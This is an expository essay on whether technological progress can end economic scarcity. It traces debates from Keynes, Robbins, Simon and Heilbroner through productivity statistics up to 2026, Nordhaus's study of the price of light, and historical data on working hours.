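# Productivity growth and human wants: does technological progress end scarcity?

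## What does the claim say, and who has disputed it?

Economists call a thing scarce when people want more of it than is available free, so they must give something else up to get more. Food, housing, medical care and spare time are scarce in this sense, but air in most places is not. Technological progress lets people produce far more in an hour of work than their great-grandparents could, and economists have long argued over whether enough progress would end scarcity. The usual argument that it would not is that human wants grow at least as fast as the means of meeting them. Introductory economics courses teach some version of this argument. A minority of economists, including a few eminent ones, have thought it wrong.

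The two sides met in print in the spring of 1966. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, had published *The Shape of Automation*, a book in which he expected great things of computers and little economic disruption from them. The sociologist Daniel Bell, recommending it in The New York Review of Books, passed on Simon's description of himself as a technological radical and an economic conservative. Robert Heilbroner, the economist who wrote *The Worldly Philosophers*, reviewed the book in the same magazine that March and seized on one forecast. Simon thought that average family income would reach $28,000 soon after 2000, in the dollars of 1966. Heilbroner carried the series on: $56,000 by 2025, $112,000 by 2045, $224,000 a century out. Well before that, he thought, demand would have to meet a ceiling, "unless the economy is to become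 a collective vomitorium," in a passage that Akst (2013), in *Automation Anxiety*, reprints. (Heilbroner gave the growth rate as 3 percent, but doubling every twenty years takes about 3.5. At a true 3 percent the last figure would be nearer $165,000, which would hardly have reassured him.)

Heilbroner worried about jobs as much as about gluttony. Machines had pushed workers out of farming and manufacturing and into services, and he expected machines to displace them there too. If total demand for marketable goods and services had a limit, so did employment, even if people worked as psychiatrists and artists.

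Simon replied in The New York Review of Books of 26 May. He agreed that workers had left the farms and factories but argued that they had not left the labour market, since unemployment was below 4 percent and falling after half a century of technical advance at nearly the current pace. He had "great respect for the ability of human beings" to find sensible uses for $112,000 a year, or for double that. He asked whether Heilbroner himself would have trouble spending $14,000, the average he projected for 1986. He wrote that the economic problems of his own generation and the next were "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance."

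In his rejoinder, also in The New York Review of Books, Heilbroner granted that the ceiling on consumption was not imminent. He expected the United States to reach it in 50 to 75 years, while the rest of the world would face scarcity for a long time. Once they reached the ceiling, Americans would turn to public jobs outside the market, shorter hours and earlier retirement. He thought these changes would come anyway, but that a ceiling would speed them up.

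Simon and Heilbroner disagreed less than their best lines suggest. Simon said he was thinking of his own generation and his children's. Heilbroner's dates work out as 2016 to 2041, after most of that period, so much of Simon's letter rebuts a forecast Heilbroner had not made. Neither offered evidence about wants, since Heilbroner relied on what he could imagine and Simon on what he trusted people to invent. Theobald (1966), an economist who campaigned for a guaranteed income, complained in the same issue that Heilbroner was taking two positions at once, predicting a ceiling but seeing no hurry to prepare for it. Heilbroner had reviewed Theobald's book alongside Simon's.

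### How much wanting does scarcity require?

The modern use of the word "scarcity" owes most to Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics, who in 1932 proposed that economics studies conduct as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses." Howson, in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, says this is still the most widely used definition of the subject. English economists had commonly defined economics by the causes of material welfare, and Robbins (1932) argued against this in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He pointed out that orchestra members earn wages just as sewage collectors do, though music feeds and houses nobody, and that a worker may spend his wages on bread or on a seat at the theatre, so a theory of wages that left out the orchestra and the theatre would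 be useless.

Much of economics, as Robbins defined it, would remain even if material goods were abundant. If factories made unlimited shoes and bread, people would still have to choose how to spend an evening, which performer to hear and where to live.

The definition also doesn't require wants to be infinite. Suppose a woman has four free hours on a Sunday and wants to spend three walking and two with her sister. Her wants total only five hours, but that is one more than she has, so her time is scarce, and a third hour of walking would mean one hour less with her sister. If she had one more free hour, her time would no longer be scarce, even though her wants hadn't changed.

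In *The scarcity definition of economics revisited*, Schmidt observes that economists after Robbins turned the definition into a problem of scarce resources and "unlimited human wants," where Robbins had written only of alternative uses. Schmidt considers this a mistake, arguing that people's wants for goods are always limited, while their desire for money in a market economy is not. The claim about money is disputable, since people generally want money for what it will buy. But Schmidt is right about Robbins's wording, and the difference changes what each side has to prove. Anyone who holds that scarcity will last need only argue that wants will stay ahead of means, which is much easier than showing that wants have no limit. And proving that wants are finite would not show that scarcity will end, because the limit might lie far above anything people will ever produce.

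### Satiation, and three claims that go under one name

Two more terms recur in the dispute. Marginal utility is the extra satisfaction a person gets from one more unit of a good, or of consumption as a whole. Satiation is the point at which consuming more adds no satisfaction. On a cold morning, a tea drinker might value the first cup highly, enjoy the second less, leave half of the third and not want a fourth. Marginal utility falls with each cup and is zero by the fourth, when the drinker is satiated with tea.

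Someone who doesn't want a fourth cup of tea can still spend the money on a newspaper or part of a bus fare. Satiation in everything at once, which economists call a bliss point, is a much stronger condition than satiation in one good. They usually exclude it by assuming non-satiation, meaning that more consumption is always worth something, however little. Marginal utility can fall steeply without breaking this assumption. An extra pound might be worth an eighth as much to someone eight times richer, but it would still be worth something to her.

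Non-satiation appeals to economists partly for technical reasons. Kenneth Arrow famously proved that competitive markets reach a point where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. According to *The Effects of Bliss on Welfare Economics*, the proof depends on a definition that is valid only when consumers are insatiable. If consumers can be satiated, the result can fail, because a consumer who wants nothing more has no motive to sell his surplus goods and may keep them even though his neighbour would benefit from them. Economists therefore have a reason to assume insatiability that does not come from observing consumers, so the assumption's popularity is poor evidence that it is true.

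People often conflate three claims when they say that progress will not satisfy human wants.

One claim is that wants will never be exhausted. However rich people become, they will always want some further good or service enough to give up time or effort for it. This claim treats non-satiation as a forecast, which can be tested by looking at what people buy and how much they work as their incomes rise. Heilbroner's ceiling directly contradicts it.

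Another claim is that growth will not leave people satisfied. This is about how people feel, which is a separate question from whether their wants can be exhausted. One person may accept every pay rise offered and still be content in years without one, while another may have lost all interest in buying things and be miserable for reasons unrelated to money. Surveys of happiness are therefore evidence about whether growth brings contentment, but only weak evidence about whether people would turn down a larger income.

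The remaining claim is that some things will stay scarce whatever happens to people's appetite for goods in general. Only one house can be nearest the sea, and a particular singer can perform on only so many evenings a year. The claim depends on people wanting these things, but their wants need not be insatiable. If two people each want that house and nothing else, it is scarce. The claim could therefore hold even if total demand stopped growing at Heilbroner's ceiling, because rich families might still outbid one another for houses by the sea.

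Arguments about abundance go wrong when a writer proves one of these claims and then asserts another. High land prices in a capital city do not show that its residents want more bread, and residents who have plenty of food may still want to live in a better location.

### Keynes's forecast of 1930

Before Heilbroner, Keynes (1930) asked in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during a world slump, how people would live a hundred years later. He estimated that the ordinary person's standard of living had hardly changed from about 2000 BC to 1700, with the best periods at most twice as good as others. Since then it had risen about fourfold in Europe and the United States, despite enormous population growth. Capital growing at 2 percent a year would multiply some seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 percent a year. He concluded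 that by 2030 people in "progressive countries" would live between four and eight times as well as in 1930. This requires average growth of only 1.4 percent a year for the bottom of the range and 2.1 percent for the top.

Keynes admitted that human needs may seem insatiable, but he divided them into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of others, but they feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs lifts them above other people. Relative needs may have no limit, he wrote, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they." He thought absolute needs might be satisfied sooner than most people supposed.

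Keynes considered needs "satisfied" when "we prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic purposes," which is a weaker condition than satiation. A clerk who turns down overtime may still welcome higher pay, but he now values an hour of his time more than what he could buy with an hour's pay.

Keynes concluded from this that, barring important wars and any important increase in population, the economic problem would be solved, or at least within sight of solution, within a century, and so was not "the permanent problem of the human race." The unemployment that new machines caused in the meantime, which he called "technological unemployment", was a temporary maladjustment. People would still want some work out of long habit, and they would share what was left in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. The fifteen hours, which most readers remember, were therefore a concession to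 temperament, not an estimate of the labour that production would require. He thought the lasting difficulty would be how to fill the rest of the time, and the example of the idle rich discouraged him because he judged that most of them had failed at it.

Keynes allowed that relative needs may be limitless, but he based his conclusion on absolute needs alone. The closest he came to addressing relative needs was a prediction about morals. Once society no longer needed to accumulate wealth, he expected people to see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity" and to stop applauding those who kept pursuing it. That may be so, but it is a forecast about what people will admire, and compound interest does not support it. If much of what people want is to be ahead of others, an eightfold rise in everyone's income would leave that want no better satisfied.

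A second difficulty is that Keynes and Robbins meant different things by the economic problem. Keynes meant "the struggle for subsistence." Robbins, writing two years later, meant any choice among competing uses of limited means. A woman who works fifteen hours a week and is choosing between a sixteenth hour's pay and an afternoon on the river has escaped the struggle for subsistence, but she still has to give up one to get the other. Even if Keynes had been right on every point, including the hours (full-time workers still work well over fifteen), scarcity in Robbins's sense would have remained.

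### The Triple Revolution and the Automation Commission

Keynes had expected abundance to take a century. On 22 March 1964, a group of American writers, academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum in which they treated abundance as a present emergency. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal (in "broad agreement"), Theobald and Heilbroner. A critic in Modern Age counted 34 signers and reported that more than 500 newspapers and magazines had taken up the memorandum within about a year.

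The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) credited "cybernation", the joining of computers to self-regulating machines, with "almost unlimited productive capacity" and a steadily shrinking need for human labour. The other two revolutions were in weapons and human rights. The committee argued that Americans acquire the right to consume by holding jobs, so people who lose their jobs to machines fall back on meagre public relief and can buy little. Firms then produce less and more jobs disappear. In its account, this leaves factories and workers idle in a country able to supply everyone's needs. As evidence the committee cited growth in output per man-hour above 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, official unemployment that had not fallen below 5.5 percent so far that decade, and its own estimate that over eight million people wanted work, double the official count. It proposed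 cutting the link between jobs and income and guaranteeing every family an adequate income "as a matter of right."

Simon mocked this picture in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*. He wrote that the alarmists offered a choice between eating to the point of vomiting and being bored by unwanted leisure, except that the jobless would have no money for the food. But the committee had an answer. Its members were describing a potential abundance that a faulty system of distribution kept from becoming actual, so they did not need to claim that anyone would stop wanting things.

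The signers' argument was weaker on unmet needs. For the transition they proposed building up to a million low-cost homes a year, along with new transit systems, dams, ports and recreation facilities, and training an additional 100,000 teachers annually. They estimated that each billion dollars of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs. These proposals imply that the country still had plenty of uses for labour. Two of the signers, Theobald and the car worker James Boggs, evidently saw the problem. They dissented in a footnote, arguing that such proposals suited an economy of scarcity better than the transition to abundance.

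Bell made the same criticism in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He cited a National Planning Association estimate that meeting even modest national goals for health, education, transport and cities by 1975 would cost more than $1,130 billion. That was about $150 billion more than the entire national product would be if the economy grew 4 percent a year. He argued that the country needed both more automation and full employment to meet so many needs. He attributed the unemployment that did exist to slow growth in the late 1950s.

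By then Bell was a member of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress had created in August 1964 to study the question. Its fourteen members came from business, unions, universities and public life, and included the growth economist Robert Solow. Unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent when the Commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). The first page of the Commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), describes as "extreme" the view that the United States was on the verge of "a glut of productivity" large enough to make gainful employment obsolete. The members rejected that view and, equally, the complacent view that technology posed no serious problems. They found that productivity was growing faster than before the war, but without a sharp break.

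Their main argument is that technology does displace particular workers, but the general level of unemployment depends on whether spending grows fast enough to keep up with productivity and the labour force. "The basic fact," the members wrote, "is that technology eliminates jobs, not work." Suppose output per hour rises by 3 percent a year and the labour force by 1.5 percent, while average hours fall by half a percent. Total output must then grow by about 4 percent a year to keep the unemployment rate steady. Unemployment rises if spending grows more slowly than that and falls if it grows faster, whatever the technology. The record fitted this argument. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4 percent a year and unemployment crept up. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, helped by tax cuts and other expansionary policy, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to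 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, although no one had slowed technological change.

This was a strong reply to anyone who blamed computers for the unemployment of the early 1960s. As a general claim, though, it rests on an unstated premise, since extra spending can create work only while there is something that people, or governments on their behalf, would buy if they had the money. The Commission could easily show that this was true in 1966. It could point to deficient health care, polluted air and water, decaying cities, and nearly 35 million Americans below the poverty line in 1963. But Congress had asked it to consider only the coming decade, and its chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that it had not tried to deal with the distant future. The members therefore did not address Heilbroner's ceiling of 2016 to 2041, and by Simon's account he praised their report.

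They also agreed with the Triple Revolution committee more on policy than on diagnosis. They recommended an income floor for families and public service jobs for people whom no one else would hire, both of which a person could support without believing that scarcity would end.

Predictions of imminent abundance did not come true. In *Health Care and the United States Economic System*, the health economist Victor Fuchs (1972) recalled writers who had promised a decade earlier that within ten years nobody would need to work. He observed that even an economy with no waste and no idle resources would produce far less than people would like to have. Akst suspects that the intellectuals of the period were not very materialistic and so underestimated how much everyone else wanted goods. That is a guess about motives, though it fits Heilbroner's inability to imagine what a family would do with $112,000.

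Wassily Leontief, another future Nobel laureate in economics, raised a different objection when he reviewed the Commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He asked readers to imagine a national commission on the employment of horses, appointed in 1907. Its staff would have found the number of horses growing, their rations improving and their hours getting shorter, and would have projected that these trends would continue. The United States had some twenty million horses in 1910. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced them, and no amount of deficit spending could have kept the horses employed. Americans wanted more transport and more food than ever, but machines supplied both more cheaply.

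Leontief's fable doesn't assume that wants have a limit, which makes it harder to answer than Heilbroner's. People could keep wanting more forever and still find that no one would pay for their labour. He concluded that the question to ask was how the national product would be divided between people who work for hire and those who own capital, land and other natural resources. He noted that a horse that owned stocks and bonds, or valuable real estate, would have prospered long after the draft animals had lost their jobs.

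## How much has productivity risen?

Heilbroner and Simon disagreed about what people would do with their future incomes, but both based their arguments on incomes doubling every twenty years. Whether that rate was reasonable depends mainly on how fast productivity grows. Economists usually define productivity as output per hour of work.

### How statisticians measure it

The basic measure of productivity is an index of real output divided by an index of hours worked. Statisticians calculate real output by taking the value of what firms sold and removing the change in prices. Suppose a bakery's revenue doubles over ten years while the price of bread rises by half. Its real output has risen by a third (2 divided by 1.5), and if the bakers work the same hours as before, so has their productivity. Any error in the price index causes an error in the productivity figures. If the statisticians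 wrongly thought that bread had doubled in price, they would record no gain at all.

The American figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) include hours worked by employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers. The Bureau subtracts paid time off and adds hours people work off the clock. Its measure of business output leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households, including owner-occupied housing. The remaining businesses produced about 77 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025. The headline figure therefore excludes state schools and charity hospitals, although people want schooling and medical care at least as much as most of what firms sell.

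Output per hour can rise without any advance in technology. A man with a mechanical digger shifts more earth in an hour than a man with a shovel, even if the digger is an old design. Economists use a second measure, total factor productivity, to separate better methods from more equipment. In its simplest form the relation is:

growth of output per hour = growth of total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

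Suppose output per hour grows by 2.1 percent a year, capital per hour grows by 3 percent, and the owners of capital receive a third of all income. The extra capital then contributes one percentage point, and total factor productivity accounts for the other 1.1. Economists calculate total factor productivity as a remainder, so it includes the effect of inventions along with whatever they failed to measure, such as errors in the price indexes.

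The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress preferred output per man-hour as a measure of technological change. It acknowledged that output per man-hour also depends on workers' education, skill, health and equipment, but thought that any large change in the pace of technology would most likely appear there. Output per man-hour is also the better measure for the question of scarcity, because it indicates how much people can have for an hour's work, whatever the reason.

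### The long record

Continuous records of hours worked don't go back to 1800, so for the earliest period economists rely on income per head. The Maddison Project, which compiles historical estimates of national income, puts average world income per head at about $1,100 in 1820 and about $15,000 in 2018, in 2011 prices. American income per head rose about twentyfold over the same period.

Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat have assembled estimates of output per hour in advanced countries from 1890 onwards. They find a large wave of growth in the twentieth century, which they connect with electricity, the internal combustion engine and other inventions of the late nineteenth century, and a much smaller wave around 2000, which they connect with computers. Official growth rates allow a rough check for the United States. Output per hour grew by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947,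 which slightly more than doubled it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts growth in nonfarm businesses at 2.1 percent a year since 1947, which multiplies output per hour by a little more than five. An American in 2026 therefore produces about eleven times as much in an hour as an American did in 1909.

A small difference in the growth rate makes a large difference to productivity over a lifetime. The table compares the Commission's figures, in the first four rows, with the Bureau's.

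| Sector and period | Growth of output per hour, percent a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Private economy, 35 years to 1945 | 2.0 | 35 |
| Private economy, 1947–65 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Private economy without farming, 1947–65 | 2.5 | 28 |
| Manufacturing, 1947–65 | 2.6 | 27 |
| Nonfarm business, 1947–2026 | 2.1 | 33 |
| Nonfarm business, 2007–19 | 1.5 | 47 |
| Nonfarm business, 2019–26 | 2.1 | 33 |
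| Manufacturing, 1987–2026 | 2.1 | 33 |
| Manufacturing, 2007–19 | 0.1 | about 700 |
| Manufacturing, 2019–26 | 0.5 | about 140 |

The Commission's members were impressed that the product of an hour's work might double in 24 years, "not much more than half a working lifetime." They still saw no technological revolution in the figures, and the table helps to explain why. Much of the acceleration after the war came from farming, where productivity was rising very fast. The national average also rose whenever a farm hand moved to a factory where an hour's work produced more, even if productivity on the farm and in the factory stayed the same. Outside farming, growth rose from 2 percent a year before the war, a period that included the Depression, to 2.5 percent after it.

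The three trade union leaders on the Commission, Joseph Beirne, Albert Hayes and Walter Reuther, were more alarmed by the same numbers. In a comment that two other members joined, they pointed to an increase of more than 50 percent in the trend rate and regretted that the report lacked urgency. Their figure was right for the whole private economy, but outside farming the trend rate rose by only a quarter. Others expected productivity growth to keep accelerating. *Automation and the State*, a 1960s essay in Commentary, gives growth rates of 2 percent a year to 1947, then about 3 percent to 1960 and 3.6 percent from 1960 to 1963. Three years is too short to establish a trend, particularly when the period begins around a recession, since output per hour usually jumps in the recovery.

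Productivity growth slowed after 1965. If productivity outside farming rose by 2.5 percent a year from 1947 to 1965 and by 2.1 percent over the whole period to 2026, it must have risen by about 2 percent a year after 1965, which is roughly the pre-war rate. This figure is approximate because the Bureau has revised its series since the Commission used them. At 2 percent a year, an hour's work produces a little over three times as much in 2026 as in 1965. At the 3.2 percent that the Commission recorded for the private economy, it would have produced nearly seven times as much.

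The Bureau's averages imply that output per hour in American manufacturing grew about 3.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2007, faster than the Commission's postwar rates for manufacturing and for the private economy as a whole. Over the next eighteen and a half years, to the middle of 2026, it rose by less than 5 percent in total. Services, which economists often blame for weak productivity growth, can't explain this near standstill in manufacturing.

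### The latest figures, and what AI has added

Productivity growth has recently looked much stronger. According to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of 3.6 percent. At that rate, output per hour would double in less than fifteen years.

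One quarter is weak evidence of the trend, however. Business productivity fell at an annual rate of 1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, then rose at rates of 4.5, 5.2 and 1.6 percent in the next three. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, nonfarm productivity grew by 2.4 percent, only slightly above its average growth rate since 1947. Factory productivity fell at an annual rate of 0.5 percent during the latest surge, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026).

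Many people suspect that artificial intelligence caused the better numbers. Reuters reports that economists and policymakers expect spending on AI to bring significant productivity gains, but this doesn't measure what AI has done so far. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* reported a similar jump in 2025 and noted that businesses were investing heavily in AI at the time. The timing suggests a link, but productivity has jumped in single quarters many times before.

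National figures cannot isolate technology's effect on productivity, because output per hour also depends on investment, management and how fully firms use their capacity. AI spending complicates the figures further, because a new data centre counts as output when it is built, whether or not it later helps anyone get more work done.

Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the latest year, 0.9 percentage points above the average for 2007 to 2019. That difference is a rough estimate of AI's contribution. It is probably too high, because growth had already picked up. Business productivity rose 3 percent in 2024, and growth has averaged 2.1 percent since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. But the estimate assumes that growth would otherwise have stayed at its 2007 to 2019 rate. If it would have slowed further without AI, then AI has added more than 0.9 points.

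The Commission's studies also give a reason not to make too much of a small early effect. Frank Lynn studied twenty major innovations and found that the average time from discovery to commercial use fell from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. Edwin Mansfield studied twelve innovations in four industries and found that it then took between one and fifteen years for half the firms in an industry to adopt them. The samples were small, but even in the faster postwar period new technology took many years to affect national output.

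### The price of light

All these figures depend on price indexes, which the economist William Nordhaus suspected were badly wrong over long periods. In a 1994 paper, he tested them on light. Light is a good test case because people have always wanted it and its quantity can be expressed in the same unit at every date. The lumen measures how much light a source gives off, and a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. A traditional 60-watt bulb gives off 860 lumens.

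The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how Nordhaus took some of the measurements himself. He burned 20 pounds of wood and recorded the firelight with a light meter for the three hours it lasted. He then bought a Roman oil lamp, filled it with sesame oil and measured its light too. Once he knew how much light a given amount of fuel produced, he could calculate how many hours people had to work to pay for 1,000 lumen-hours, a little more than the 60-watt bulb gives in an hour.

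HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* cites an estimate that producing an hour of a modern bulb's light took 58 hours of work in the Stone Age, mostly spent gathering wood. By 1800 it took a little over five hours. The journalist Ingraham (2017) reports that sixty hours of work, which once provided about an hour of this light, now provides more than fifty years of it. An hour of light therefore takes about half a second of work today, and the working time required has fallen by a factor of roughly 40,000 since 1800.

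Almost all the improvement was recent. In an interview in WFDD's *History light 6 minutes and 47 seconds*, Nordhaus says that progress was very modest from Babylonian times to about 1800, followed by "an enormous change in the pace of improvement." Better lamps explain much of the improvement. A whale-wax candle gave 0.1 lumens per watt, an 1883 electric bulb gave 2.6, and a 1992 compact fluorescent gave 68, nearly 700 times as much as the candle. The rest came from energy getting cheaper relative to wages.

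Econlib's *William D. Nordhaus* reports that the price of light in 1992, adjusted for inflation, was less than a tenth of one percent of its price in 1800. Counting the rise in wages would make the fall even larger.

An ordinary price index can miss most of such a change because of how statisticians handle new products. Suppose a candle costs 10 cents and gives 10 units of light, while a new lamp costs 20 cents to run and gives 200 units. The price of light has fallen 90 percent, from 1 cent a unit to a tenth of a cent. But if statisticians follow the price of candles until people stop buying them, then switch to the price of running lamps, they never compare the two, and the index records no fall at the changeover. If the same thing happens with gas, electric bulbs and fluorescent tubes, the errors multiply. Nordhaus concluded that economists had substantially underestimated the growth of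 both output and real wages.

Light alone could not have caused much of that error, because people spend so little on it. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that the world has spent 0.72 percent of its GDP on light for 300 years. When spending on a good stays at a constant share of income, the gain from its falling price is roughly that share multiplied by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the price fell. The post assumes that the cost of light fell over 6,000 years from 45 hours of work to one second, a factor of 162,000, whose natural logarithm is about 12. It concludes that people are 90 percent richer than they would be with Babylonian lighting. But 12 times 0.0072 is 0.086, so the gain is closer to 9 percent, and the post seems to have misplaced a decimal point.

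A nine percent gain from one good is useful but small compared with a twentyfold rise in income per head. Nordhaus's larger conclusion therefore holds only if many other goods resemble light, which was an unusually favourable choice. The working time needed to buy bread or a haircut has not fallen by a factor of tens of thousands. Medicine and communication may be better comparisons, since an antibiotic or a telephone call does things no money could buy in 1800, but neither field has a unit as convenient as the lumen. The Economist's *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) agrees that standard measures miss some of the benefit of innovation, as light shows, and argues that the problem is worse in rich economies, where people increasingly buy made-to-order services and the quality of an experience.

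The lumen-hour is also an imperfect measure of what people want from light. Our World in Data estimates that annual use of artificial light rose from 1,100 lumen-hours per person in 1800 to 13 million in 2000. That is an increase from running one 60-watt bulb for less than an hour and a half a year to running nearly two day and night. The first hour of reading after dark was surely worth more than the ten-thousandth hour of a lit corridor. On the other hand, lumen-hours don't measure the benefit of electric light not smoking, smelling or dripping wax.

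Nordhaus's work makes it likely that official statistics understate the growth of output per hour, but data on lighting alone can't show by how much. His work is less useful for explaining why growth slowed after 1965, because errors in the indexes could explain the slowdown only if they had grown. If productivity has risen more than twentyfold, rather than elevenfold as the statistics show, people's wants have kept up with a larger increase in means than economists thought.

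### Were Simon's forecasts right?

Simon expected average family income to be $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, but he didn't say in his letter to The New York Review of Books whether he had allowed for inflation. The Census Bureau reported median family income, unadjusted for inflation, of about $29,500 in 1986 and $58,400 in 2006. Simon's forecasts were less than half the actual figures if he meant the dollars of those years, and much too high if he meant 1966 dollars.

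He almost certainly meant 1966 dollars. Akst describes the $28,000 that way. If the 3.5 percent annual growth in his forecast included even moderate inflation, he was predicting that real incomes would grow more slowly than productivity was growing at the time. That would be an odd forecast from a man who called himself a technological radical. His argument with Heilbroner was also about how much families would be able to buy, which depends on real income.

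Consumer prices were about 3.4 times their 1966 level in 1986 and 6.2 times in 2006. Dividing the Census figures by those amounts gives the comparison:

| Year | Simon's forecast | Median family income, 1966 dollars | Income as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | – | $7,500 | – |
| 1986 | $14,000 | $8,700 | 62 percent |
| 2006 | $28,000 | $9,400 | 34 percent |

Simon wrote of an average, so he may have been referring to the mean, which high incomes pull above the median. The mean was around $10,000 in 1986 and $12,000 in 2006, still less than half his forecast for 2006.

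Simon's forecast looked less rash when he made it. In *An Economic Bust for the Baby Boom*, the economist Frank Levy (1986) records that real median family income grew by 30 percent during Eisenhower's eight years in office and by another 30 percent under Kennedy and Johnson. That is about 3.3 percent a year, and Simon assumed only slightly faster growth. But the typical family gained nothing between 1973 and 1986. Levy's figure for 1973, $28,000 in 1984 dollars, converts to about $8,700 in 1966 dollars, the same as the figure for 1986.

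Faulty price indexes seem to account for only part of the miss. They would have to have overstated inflation by about 2.7 percentage points a year for forty years to bring the 2006 median up to $28,000. In 1996 a commission of economists under Michael Boskin, which the Senate Finance Committee had appointed to examine the consumer price index, estimated the overstatement at 1.1 points a year. Correcting for that over the whole period would raise the 2006 figure to about $14,500, about half of what Simon expected.

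Slow productivity growth explains only part of the gap. Output per hour roughly doubled between 1966 and 2006, while the median family's real income rose by a quarter. Families became smaller, employers paid more of their workers' compensation as health insurance, and high earners took a larger share of the gains. More recently, output per hour rose 2.2 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while real hourly compensation fell 0.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

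Simon was therefore wrong about how rich the average family would become, but his error doesn't support Heilbroner's idea of a ceiling on demand. If demand had reached a ceiling, families would have had money they did not care to spend, but the typical family of 2006 had only a third of the income Simon had forecast. The figures don't refute Heilbroner either, since he expected the ceiling at much higher incomes than the average family reached. Some American families did earn Simon's $28,000, or about $174,000 in 2006 dollars. How they spent it, and whether they kept working for more, is better evidence about a ceiling than the national average.

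## Did people take the gains as goods or as free time?

People who can produce more in an hour can have more goods for the same work, the same goods for less work, or some of each. Keynes expected his generation's grandchildren to take much of the gain as free time and to work fifteen hours a week, chiefly to keep themselves occupied. Working hours are therefore a test of his forecast. They are also evidence about Heilbroner's ceiling, because people running out of things to buy would have little reason to keep working for more money.

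### Hours of work since 1870

Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, compiled records for fourteen countries. These are their estimates of annual hours per worker in four of them:

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
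| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |

The figures up to 1929 cover full-time production workers and the later ones cover everyone with a job, so the growth of part-time work accounts for some of the decline since 1950. The OECD, using slightly different methods, estimates that Americans worked about 1,800 hours in 2023, the British and French about 1,500, and Germans about 1,340. Keynes's fifteen-hour week would come to 780 hours a year, and even Germans work over 70 percent more than that.

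Both the working week and the number of working days have shrunk. The full-time week in Britain fell from 57 hours in 1870 to 47 in 1929, and by 2000 it was 42 hours for men and 39 for women. Public holidays and vacations together rose from 14 days a year to about 32 in Britain, from 13 to about 42 in Germany, and from 4 to 20 in the United States.

Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour working week was more plausible in 1930 than it looks now. The British working week had shortened by nine hours since 1913, and at that pace it would have reached fifteen hours in about 1986.

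Instead the British took most of the gain as goods. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts men's average hours at 2,500 in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, while output per head rose just over fivefold. If people had kept to the hours of 1931 and produced as much in each hour as they did in 2011, output per head would have risen about sevenfold. They gave up roughly a quarter of the goods they could have had in return for shorter hours. (This sum assumes that everyone's hours fell as much as men's did.)

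### What the working week leaves out

Figures for people with jobs leave out anyone who is studying, retired or keeping house. Ramey and Francis (2009) tried to account for the time of all Americans aged 14 and over from 1900 to 2005, using employment records, censuses, school attendance figures and time diaries. They defined leisure as the time left after paid work, commuting, schooling, housework, most child care, and 77 hours a week of sleep and personal care.

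The average week of an American with a job fell from 53 hours to just under 38. But a larger share of the population had jobs by 2005, so paid work per person fell only from 27.7 hours to 23. Among people aged 25 to 54, it rose slightly:

| Americans aged 25–54, hours a week | 1900 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, paid work | 49.4 | 36.8 |
| Men, work at home | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Women, paid work | 7.9 | 26.1 |
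| Women, work at home | 50.4 | 31.1 |
| Leisure, both sexes | 32.5 | 32.2 |

Men did less paid work and more at home, and women did the opposite, so each sex's total changed by only about an hour. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 cut their paid work from 21 hours a week to 3, but their schooling rose from 6 hours to 24. The large gain in leisure went to people over 65, who had 14 more hours a week. Across the whole population, leisure rose by about 10 percent, while output per hour rose more than ninefold.

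The early figures for housework are uncertain. Ramey and Francis calculate that extreme assumptions in one direction would lower their estimate of leisure in the first decades of the century by three hours a week, and that the opposite assumptions would raise it by at least two. The gain in leisure may therefore be anywhere from less than two hours to nearly seven. The estimate also depends on how activities are classified. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst, who classify child care and some other activities differently, found that leisure rose by four to nine hours a week between 1965 and 2003. None of these estimates comes near the 33 hours a week that a fall in working time from 48 hours to 15 would have freed.

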